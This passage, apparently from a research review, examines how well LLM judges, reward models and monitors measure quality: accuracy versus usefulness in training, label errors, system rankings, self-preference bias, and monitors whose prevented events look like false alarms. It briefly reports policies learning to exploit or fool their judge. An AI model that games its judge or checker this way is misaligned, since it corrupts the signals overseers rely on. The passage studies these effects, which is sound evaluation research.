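More accurate judges generally trained better policies up to an accuracy of about 81%, but not beyond it. The untrained 32B judge with the answer key was six points more accurate than the trained judge without it, but the policy it trained scored 2.25 points lower. HMMT24 again accounts for most of the difference. Without that benchmark the gap is 0.3 points, so this looks more like a tie than a reversal of the trend.

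Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the uniform groups described earlier, which give the policy nothing to learn from, however accurate the judge is. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. They are averages over eight runs, but the validation set the team used to choose the best version of each judge had only 100 answers. If the figures come from that set, as seems likely, they also overstate the trained judges' accuracy.

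The second row shows that new labels don't help every judge. Qwen3-1.7B barely improved after training on labelled examples of its own answers, and the policy it trained was no better.

### A benchmark leader that taught little mathematics

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was the best publicly available reward model on RewardBench 2 when Whitehouse and colleagues used it. The policy trained with it averaged 35.96 on the mathematics contests, barely above its starting score of 35.20. The same starting policy reached 38.84 when trained with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, given only instructions.

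An outdated test set is only one possible explanation. RewardBench 2 covers many subjects besides mathematics, and Skywork gives a score directly while Qwen reasons first. On open-ended chat prompts, the gap nearly disappeared. After adjusting for length, Skywork's policy won 43.0% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Qwen's policy won 40.1% when Qwen scored answers one at a time and 43.9% when Qwen compared every pair of answers, which takes many more judgements.

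Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the policy's improvement, while accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set predicted it much better. A test set can therefore be misleading because its questions differ from those in training, even if its labels are correct and recent.

### Few studies test a judge on both old and new answers

The direct way to find out whether a test set is out of date is to retrain a judge during policy training, then score the old and new judges on both the old and new labels. Hardly any studies report all four scores.

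Ye and Benton (2026) describe the closest case in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, the judge, learned to imitate Opus's critiques and scores. Every few hundred steps, Opus graded new stories from the model being trained to write, and the judge trained on those grades too.

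Ye and Benton then trained new policies from scratch against the judges from successive rounds. Near the starting policy, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later judges agreed with the expert consistently better than the earlier ones did. Policies trained against the second- and third-round judges reached the level of a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, but those trained against the first-round judge did not.

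A test on the starting policy's stories would therefore have shown a tie between judges that differed in usefulness. This is good evidence that the test was out of date, although it would not have ranked the less useful judges higher. The later judges had also seen thousands more graded stories, which could explain their advantage. But if those extra stories had improved their grading in general, they should have helped on the old stories too, and they barely did. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

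New labels can go out of date quickly. When the judge learned the expert's scores but not its critiques, each update restored agreement on the current stories, but within 200 steps the policy was again exploiting the judge's errors.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the reward model on the policy's answers without new labels. The reward model predicts the average score for each prompt, treats answers that score well above that as good and those well below it as bad, and learns from this split. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy, the reward model's accuracy on one set of human preference pairs fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. Yet a new policy trained with the updated reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.20% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.31% with the original.

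A developer who relied on that set alone would have rejected the better reward model. Its accuracy rose on the other five benchmarks, and its average across all six rose from 76.0% to 76.7%. With a stronger policy, Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose on all six. The main results do not include accuracy on independently labelled answers from the new policy, which would show whether the reward model had improved where it was in use. Training a reward model on its own scores is also risky, because an answer it wrongly scores highly counts as a good example. One variant, which used each group's average score to separate good examples from bad, cut average accuracy to 69.0%.

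Judges and policies can also improve together. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, compared a fixed judge with one that trained alongside the policy:

| Task | Judge's accuracy, fixed | Judge's accuracy, retrained | Policy's success, fixed judge | Policy's success, retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer | 86.0% | 88.7% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Text-based household game | 47.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
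| Coding (LiveBench) | 27.8% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 40.0% |

In the first two rows, accuracy measures how well the judge assesses single steps. In the coding row, the judge writes unit tests, and accuracy is the share of tests that are correct. The judge's accuracy and the policy's score both rose in every row, but in coding the judge gained 45 points and the policy only 1.2. The gain in computer use is about three of the 230 tasks. None of these results separates old outputs from new ones, so they can't show whether the judge became worse on the old ones.

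An earlier experiment, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), looks more like a reversal. In it, one model writes answers, grades them and grades its own grading. Between the second and fourth rounds of training, its agreement with human rankings fell from 66.64% to 62.96%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.66% to 39.44%. But the last two rounds trained the model only to write better answers, not to judge them. Each round also built on the one before, so the rising win rate doesn't show that the judge became more useful for training as its agreement fell.

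Some judges stay reliable without retraining. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted a judge on answers from four other models so that its probabilities matched how often answers were correct. The judge then stayed fixed while the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained against it. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the probabilities continued to track the policy's true accuracy, and the average reward never exceeded it. A longer run or a stronger policy might still have exposed a weakness. In the mathematics experiment by Huang and colleagues, the policy began to fool the fine-tuned checker only after about 450 steps.

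### How wrong labels can favour the worse judge

A new test set can still have wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels on a right-or-wrong test are mistaken:

| Judge | Right where the label is right | Right where the label is wrong | Agreement with labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the labellers' | 95% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
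| Repeats most of the labellers' errors | 95% | 20% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The last judge is the least accurate but agrees most with the labels. Any judge that agrees with more than 90% of the labels on this test must be repeating some of the labellers' errors.

Random errors in the labels shrink the measured gap between two judges but don't change their order, as long as the judges' own mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. A 10% error rate, for example, reduces a true gap of 10 points to 8. The order can flip when a judge makes the same mistakes as the labellers, which is a particular danger if the same people or the same model labelled both the judge's training data and its test set.

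The best-known evidence comes from older work on image and text classifiers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers then chose between the original label and the algorithm's suggestion without knowing which was which. The workers confirmed an error in only about half of the flagged cases, so a model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

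Correcting the labels also affected which classifier looked better. On the images with corrected labels, smaller models tended to do better than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones had learned the labellers' systematic errors. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers calculated that the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

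### Judges that outgrow their labellers

A judge can become more accurate than the people or model that labelled its training data. Burns and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong language models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − supervisor)

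If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the strong model could reach 90%, and the student reaches 81%, then the student has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%. Ye and Benton use the same measure for their story-writing policies.

The student in this example is 21 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on right-or-wrong questions. The two must therefore disagree on at least 21% of the questions, and can agree on at most 79%. A perfect copy of the supervisor would agree with it on every question but be no more accurate. The more a judge improves on its labeller, the lower their maximum possible agreement.

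When training encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it learned from a GPT-2-level model's labels to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Stronger models trained this way also repeated fewer of the weaker model's mistakes. However, the results were much weaker for reward models, which matter most here.

The experiment by Whitehouse and colleagues may contain a recent example. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers used to train the 32B judge, but the policy reached 41.29 with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 43.41 with the 32B judge. This doesn't prove that the 32B judge was more accurate, because GPT-OSS-120B may have had the answer key when it labelled the answers but did not have it when it scored the policy.

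Good and bad judges both disagree with a weak labeller, so low agreement alone is not a sign that a judge is good. To tell the two apart, a developer needs better labels on the disputed items or an outcome that doesn't depend on the labeller, such as a unit test result.

### When people disagree about the right label

Some items have no single right label. Raters may reasonably differ over whether a summary is concise or a reply is rude. People who build test sets usually replace these ratings with one value, such as the median, and treat it as the truth, which hides the disagreement.

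He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the effect on three software engineering test sets: code summaries (three ratings each), messages describing code changes (six) and code readability (nine). Raters often disagreed. All six raters of a message gave it the same score in only 8.5% of cases for how well it described the change, and in 21% for how well it explained the reason.

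An LLM judge can appear to outperform people on disputed items. Human raters scored how well messages explained the reason for a change, and their scores differed by at least two points on half of the messages. On that half, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human rating, but only 0.40 among the human raters.

The comparison is unfair because a median smooths out the quirks of individual raters, which makes it easier to agree with than another person. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

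Selecting the items on which certain people disagreed creates a second bias, because those people's agreement on them will be low by construction. An outside judge has an advantage because the selection didn't depend on its ratings. He and colleagues showed this on the code summaries. On disputed items, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters by 0.43 on how well a summary covered the code. When a person took the judge's role as a control, that person seemed to beat the other raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

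Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fair human baseline on every criterion, although the differences for readability and for one criterion on the messages were small or not statistically significant. Newer models did not consistently do better. On one criterion for Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.58, Claude Opus 4.8 0.59, GPT-5.5 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.49, compared with 0.84 for a person.

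Disputed labels cannot fully explain these low scores, because the newer models also fell short on items where all the raters agreed. But alpha also falls when a judge uses the scale differently from people. If a judge always scores one point lower than people do, it gets a low alpha even though it puts every item in the right order. That one-point difference would matter little in GRPO, which subtracts the group average.

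In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues address the problem when ratings are collected, by letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to pick one. Suppose a sarcastic reply could fairly be called rude or acceptable. If raters pick "acceptable" when forced to choose and the judge picks "rude", an ordinary test counts an error even though the raters and the judge would each accept either answer.

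In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. This is evidence that disputed labels can change which judge a developer picks, as well as the judges' scores.

### Re-labelling without seeing the old label

If one judge agrees with the labels less than another judge does, blind re-labelling can help show whether the judge or the labels are wrong. New raters label the items again without seeing the old labels or either judge's verdict. Raters who see an earlier answer may go along with it, and a judge's written explanation may persuade them even when it is wrong.

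For right-or-wrong verdicts, the raters need to re-label only the items on which the two judges differ. Where both judges give the same verdict, a corrected label helps or hurts them equally. Suppose judge A matches 880 of 1,000 labels and judge B matches 860. They give different verdicts on 100 items, where A matches 60 labels and B matches 40. There are three likely outcomes:

- The new labels also favour A by about 60 to 40. The old labels were a fair guide, and B is probably the worse judge.
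- The new labels favour B by, say, 65 to 35. B now leads by 30 items instead of trailing by 20, and a split this uneven is three standard errors away from an even one.
- The raters split on most items or accept either verdict. These items can't show which judge is better, and a larger majority vote would only hide the disagreement.

Re-labelling only the items that B got wrong would bias the comparison, because every changed label would count in B's favour. If the new raters make random errors 10% of the time, they would change about 14 of B's 140 misses and raise its score from 860 to 874, even if every old label had been correct. Re-labelling all the items on which the judges differ avoids this bias, because a changed label can help either judge.

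Blind re-labelling can still produce wrong labels, because the new raters may share the old raters' misconceptions or be unable to check a difficult proof or a long program. Re-labelling old answers also can't fix a test set that is out of date, so the raters should label a sample of the current policy's answers too.

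## Does a judge that agrees with people on single answers rank whole systems correctly?

A judge that agrees with people on most single answers can still put two systems in the wrong order. A ranking averages the judge's verdicts over hundreds of prompts, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors that consistently favour the same system add up. Judges that agree more with people usually rank systems better, but there are clear exceptions.

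### Why random errors cancel and bias does not

Suppose system A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and system B on the other 45%. Judge 1 is wrong 30% of the time, whichever system deserves to win. Judge 2 recognises 98% of B's wins but only 72% of A's, perhaps because B writes in a style it favours. Out of every 100 prompts, they do the following:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 83.7% |
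| A's wins wrongly given to B | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| B's wins wrongly given to A | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Net loss for A | 3 | 14.5 |
| Reported share for A | 52% | 40.5% |
| Order of the systems | Right | Wrong |

Judge 1 makes nearly twice as many mistakes, but most of them offset each other. Almost all of judge 2's mistakes hurt A.

If system A's true share of wins against system B is w, and a judge errs at random at a rate e, the judge will report a share of ½ + (1 − 2e)(w − ½). Any error rate below 50% shrinks A's lead but doesn't change which system is ahead. For example, if A truly wins 55% of comparisons and the judge gets 30% of them wrong, A's reported share is 52%.

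A smaller lead takes more prompts to detect. With n prompts, the standard error of judge 1's figure is √(0.52 × 0.48 / n), or about 0.5/√n, so the two-point lead is twice the standard error only when n reaches about 2,500. A perfect judge would need about 400 prompts. With 100 prompts, judge 1 gets the order right only about two times in three. Adding prompts makes judge 2 more likely to report the wrong order.

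Judge 2 would still rank the systems correctly if A were much better. It puts A ahead when 0.72w + 0.02(1 − w) exceeds 0.5, which happens once A truly wins more than about 69% of prompts. A biased judge can therefore rank two systems correctly when they differ widely in quality but get the order wrong when they are close.

A judge that treats every system alike can still rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that such a judge's scores can identify the right ranking when answers have two quality levels, such as right and wrong. With three or more levels, this guarantee fails. Suppose system X always writes answers worth 1 point, while system Y writes answers worth 2 points 60% of the time and 0 points otherwise. Y is better, averaging 1.2 points to X's 1. A judge that scores half of all 2-point answers as 1, and makes no other mistakes, gives Y an average of 0.9 and ranks it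 below X.

### JuStRank: 48 judges and 63 systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of how well judges rank systems. In it, 48 judges scored 63 systems' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each used in four ways: giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing a label from "very bad" to "very good", answering yes or no to whether the answer is good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and comparing the answer with one from a fixed model.

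They compared each judge's ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with verbal labels, reached 0.83, which means it put about 91.5% of pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o.

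Judges that did better on the original RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, did not always rank systems better. This is weak evidence that a judge can be better at single verdicts but worse at ranking systems, because RewardBench and the system-ranking test use different questions and human labels. Gera and colleagues add that the language models received slightly different instructions in the two tests, and that developers may have tuned some newer reward models to RewardBench.

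The format of a judge's verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Scores and verbal labels produced significantly better rankings than yes/no probabilities or comparisons with a fixed model. A developer who tests a judge on single answers in one format and then ranks systems in another may learn little from the test.

Two traits, invisible in a judge's accuracy, went with better or worse rankings:

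- **Bias towards particular systems.** For each system, Gera and colleagues averaged the difference between its win rate according to the judge and according to people. The more this difference varied from system to system, the worse the judge's ranking (a correlation of −0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th with people but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.
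- **Decisiveness.** Some judges exaggerate real differences. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. More decisive judges ranked systems better (a correlation of 0.55), perhaps because wider gaps are easier to detect with 500 prompts.

The correlation with bias is partly true by construction, since a judge whose win rates differ from people's by different amounts for different systems will tend to rank those systems differently. The correlation is still consistent with the two-judges example, in which the judge with fewer errors ranked the systems less accurately because all its errors affected one system.

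### AlpacaEval's own evaluators

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that several of the training experiments used, allows a cleaner comparison. Its documentation lists both agreement and rank correlation for a set of possible judges, using the same pool of human votes. Agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the majority of four people on about 650 prompts. Rank correlation is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of nine models and the human ranking.

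| Judge | Agreement with people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| alpaca_eval_gpt4 (the original default) | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 with a basic prompt | 66.9% | 0.88 |
| One person | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| lmsys_gpt4 | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

The rule that picks the longer answer agrees with the majority almost as often as one person does, yet its ranking of systems is close to useless because all its errors favour wordy systems. ChatGPT's agreement with people is five points lower, but it ranks the nine models far better. The gap between the two ranking correlations is large, even for only nine models.

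The apparent win of lmsys_gpt4 over the original default means much less, because with nine models a Spearman correlation of 0.98 corresponds to one pair of neighbours in the wrong order and 0.97 to two such pairs. AlpacaEval's documentation warns against relying on these correlations.

The 12 automatic judges in the full table form 66 pairs, four of which tie on one of the two measures. In 49 of the other 62, the judge with higher agreement also ranks systems more accurately, and in 13 it ranks them less accurately. Seven of those 13 pairs include lmsys_gpt4. The developers left out most judges with a correlation below about 0.7, so the table may not be typical.

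In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced the default judge with one based on GPT-4 Turbo, which gives a probability instead of a plain verdict. Two rows of the table share a label, and the second seems to be the new judge, because its low price, high speed and weak preference for length match the new judge's description. If so, the new judge agreed with people less often than the old one (65.7% against 69.2%) and also ranked the nine models worse (0.78 against 0.97). The switch therefore doesn't show a less accurate judge producing a better ranking on the same test.

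The new judge did better in a larger comparison of 38 models, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised this to 0.98 without changing any verdicts. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the prompt was. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate how often each model would beat the baseline if both answers were equally long.

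The correction moved GPT-4-0613 up 20 places. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07), but it suggests that removing one known bias from the totals can improve a ranking even if the judge is no better at judging single answers.

### Search engines and disputed relevance

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same question long before LLM judges existed. They use test collections, in which assessors mark which documents are relevant to each search topic, and score every system against those marks. But people often disagree about relevance, so another assessor's marks might have produced a different ranking of the systems.

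In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether search systems rank differently when different people judge relevance. She worked at NIST, the US standards agency that runs the TREC evaluations. According to NIST's outline of the experiment, there were three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics. Voorhees ranked the systems many times with different combinations of these judgments. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938 between rankings, so about 97% of system pairs kept their order. The result was similar for other topics, scoring measures and kinds of assessor.

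Rankings can stay stable despite this much disagreement because every system is scored with the same judgments. If one assessor has a narrow idea of relevance, all the systems lose points, and there is no particular reason to expect one system to match that assessor's taste better than the others.

That last condition has become harder to meet. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a newer test collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Eight retrieval researchers, two per topic, judged documents again without seeing the old grades. Overlap, the number of documents both sides call relevant divided by the number either does, was only 0.15, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's study. Yet tau was 0.897, almost the same as the 0.890 the paper lists for Voorhees.

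Some of the best systems nevertheless dropped sharply under the new judgments. Systems built on commercial language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also scored the human assessors as if the assessors were search systems, and estimated a practical ceiling of about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The leading systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80, so further gains might only reflect a closer match to one assessor's opinions.

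LLM judges now write many of these relevance labels, partly because people cannot keep up. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), NIST's assessors had time to cover only 22 topics and three submissions from each group. Two recent studies of Portuguese-language search tested whether LLM labels give the same rankings:

- *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) found a weighted kappa between 0.52 and 0.82 for single documents. Sixteen search systems still kept almost the same order, with tau between 0.90 and 0.93.
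- *NormasTCU* (2026) found lower values, between 0.79 and 0.87, when it ranked 15 systems by the share of relevant documents in the first ten results. Human labels were not always safer. With one person's labels, the system in third place fell to ninth, possibly because that person had judged 99 fewer documents than the reference set contained.

The main objection to LLM relevance labels is that they can be circular. Many search systems now use a language model to sort their results, and *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) uses such models as judges. If the same model both sorts the documents and labels them, it gives its own results a perfect score, and a system that sorts them better loses points wherever it differs from the model. A high tau across older and simpler systems does not rule this out, because only a few of the systems sort documents the way the judge would.

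### Current judges against 4,000 human votes

The best recent evidence on chat models is less reassuring than the older search studies. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five current judges 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems, each pair with one user's vote. Every judge compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. Han and Kim had predicted that the judges would agree poorly with single votes but still rank the systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. Agreement with single votes was poor, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67.

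| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A kappa of 0.30 was enough for a good ranking, though it would look like failure on an ordinary test. One reason is that people often disagree about which answer is better, so a single vote is a noisy label. Among these five judges, none ranked the systems better than a judge with a higher kappa. Agreement on single answers was therefore useful for choosing a judge from this group, even though it was a poor guide to how good the ranking would be.

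The two larger Claude models matched the human ranking of the systems less closely than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. If that is the reason, the human ranking is a weaker standard than the larger models' rankings. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its low scores.

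Judges do worse in some subjects. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, found that rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2025) found that on a task with definite answers, even a crude rule that looks for the reference answer in the text could rank models reasonably well.

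### Good correlations can hide errors among close systems

Kendall's tau gives every pair of systems equal weight, and in a long list most pairs are far apart. Suppose a judge ranks 63 systems but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. It gets 31 pairs wrong out of 1,953, so its tau is still 0.97. But a developer choosing between two leading models, or checking whether a new version beats the old one, needs the judge to order neighboring systems correctly.

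Test sets are often too small for such comparisons even with an unbiased judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, about a third of what judge 1 needed in the example. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) calculates that standard benchmarks are too small to separate competitive models reliably. The problem is worse when the judge compares every system with one fixed model, the anchor, that is the best or worst of the group. The anchor then wins or loses nearly every comparison, so the results reveal little about how the other systems differ. The choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

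Han and Kim measured how many verdicts it took to identify which of two systems people preferred. They used the 23 pairs in which people preferred one system by at least 60 to 40, and required the right result in 95% of random samples. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Sonnet missed this target on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. A good judge can need fewer verdicts than the number of human votes required, but the other judges were limited mostly by bias, which larger samples do not remove.

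A judge's bias can distort comparisons even between close versions of one model. A judge that overrates a whole model family overrates both versions, but one may have more of a trait the judge rewards. Dubois and colleagues asked the same GPT-4 model to answer in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. Its win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction. After the length correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

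### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge that agrees with people on single answers often ranks whole systems correctly, but not always. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim's summary of that analysis, which covered twelve judges and 1,460 comparisons, most judges also favoured sibling models. In the older JuStRank results, some judges favoured their own model, but the effect varied with how they were asked for a verdict.

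Part of the apparent favouritism may be poor judgment. A model that answers a question wrongly may also fail to see that its answer is wrong, and would prefer the same wrong answer from any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges with a baseline that allows for this, and only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained significant. But the judge's own model gains an unfair advantage in the ranking either way.

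Han and Kim's data show that a judge's favouritism does not always make its ranking wrong. The table shows how many points higher or lower each judge scored a provider's systems than people did, on a 0 to 100 scale. People ranked Google's two systems first and fourth, OpenAI's second and third, and Anthropic's three in the last three places.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
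| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | +15.5 | +12.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | +12.6 | +9.9 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +9.1 | +0.2 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +8.1 | −1.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | −11.4 | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Flash-Lite favoured its own provider's models more than any other judge, yet it tied for the best ranking. Its preferences raised systems that people ranked highly and lowered those that people ranked last. Haiku's preferences had almost the same effect, even though this meant marking down its own model family. We cannot distinguish a bias towards Google's models from the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues describe using these figures alone. If it is a bias, Flash-Lite could rank another set of systems badly if Google's models were the weakest in it.

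Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. Luna, which is from OpenAI, distorted the rankings most because it strongly preferred Anthropic's systems. Excluding judges from the same company as the system being judged would not have prevented this.

### When several judges agree

Developers without human labels often check a ranking by repeating it with a second judge. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a legal benchmark, used four judges whose rankings were nearly identical, with an average tau of 0.913 between pairs. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. But judges with the same bias would also agree, so the figure cannot replace a comparison with legal experts.

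Han and Kim tested the method on the 23 system pairs with a statistically significant human preference:

| Judges that must find the same winner | Pairs with a clear verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |

Adding a second judge filtered out most of Luna's mistakes, but only eight of the 23 comparisons still had a verdict. Adding Flash-Lite to Haiku changed nothing, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems less well than either Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, with a tau of 0.78.

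On single answers, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of the cases where none of them declared a tie. If their errors were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5% of those cases. In Arena's analysis, when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the votes, since one person can prefer an answer that most readers would reject. With one vote per pair, nobody can tell how much is noise and how much is bias that all the judges share.

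## Why can a monitor that works look worse on its own records?

A monitor's warning can prevent the event it predicts, and the warning then counts as a false alarm in the records. This makes the monitor look less accurate as the response to its warnings becomes more effective. For example, if a monitor stops a coding agent from deleting a database, the log shows no harm. Most research on this problem comes from hospitals, where prediction models warn staff about patients who may deteriorate.

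### How treatment changes the labels

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate. Precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients whom the monitor flags) are both 60%. Now suppose staff treat every flagged patient, and treatment prevents three quarters of the 60 deteriorations.

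| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 60 | 15 |
| Events among other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 60% | 15% |
| Recall | 60% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Total events | 100 | 55 |

The monitor flags the same patients in both columns, and in the second column 45 of them avoid the event. Yet the monitor now looks worse than one that never flags anyone, which would be 90% accurate. In general, if treatment prevents a share e of the flagged events, precision falls from p to p(1 − e) and recall falls from r to r(1 − e)/(1 − re).

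The monitor's predictions are no worse than before. They concern what would happen without treatment, while the labels record what happened with it.

This can also reverse a comparison between two monitors. Suppose a second hospital has a weaker monitor, whose 100 flags include only 30 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and its staff ignore the flags. Its recorded precision and recall are both 30%, higher than the first hospital's 15% and 27%, even though 100 of its patients deteriorate, compared with 55 at the first. The order reverses because the two hospitals' staff respond differently. If the second hospital's staff treated flagged patients as effectively as the first's, its precision would be 7.5%, and the first hospital's monitor would correctly rank higher.

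Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the problem in 2019, warning that prognostic models would be victims of their own success. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, add that the models with the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate. Staff may then lose trust in a model that is saving lives.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimates by simulation how large the effect could be for a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital. The study added simulated treatments to the real records of flagged patients who had not received any. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, which is worse than guessing, although its scores never changed. The AUROC fell this far because treatment removed the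 events among high-scoring patients and left those among low-scoring ones. The lowest figure is an extreme case, since no real treatment always works.

### Good figures can hide harm

Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate on its own records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit.

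Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's figures. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

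Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because it helped to bring about the deaths it predicted.

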